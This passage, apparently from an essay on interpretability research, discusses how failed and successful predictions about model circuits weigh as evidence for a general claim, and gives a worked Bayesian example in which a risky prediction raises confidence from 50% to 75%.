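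Failed predictions also differ in how strongly they count against the general claim. The noisy-carry account's failure on multiplication was mostly evidence against that account, which had been fitted to addition errors. The failed prediction about repeated names is more worrying for the general claim, because the circuit behind it is among the most thoroughly tested in the field.

A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the general claim if the task-only baseline doesn't make the same prediction. Suppose you start out 50% confident in the claim. If the baseline makes the same prediction, success is nearly as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, say 85% compared with 90%, so a success raises your confidence only to 51%. A prediction like the one about `@@` is riskier. It might come true 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, so a success would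 raise your confidence to 75%.
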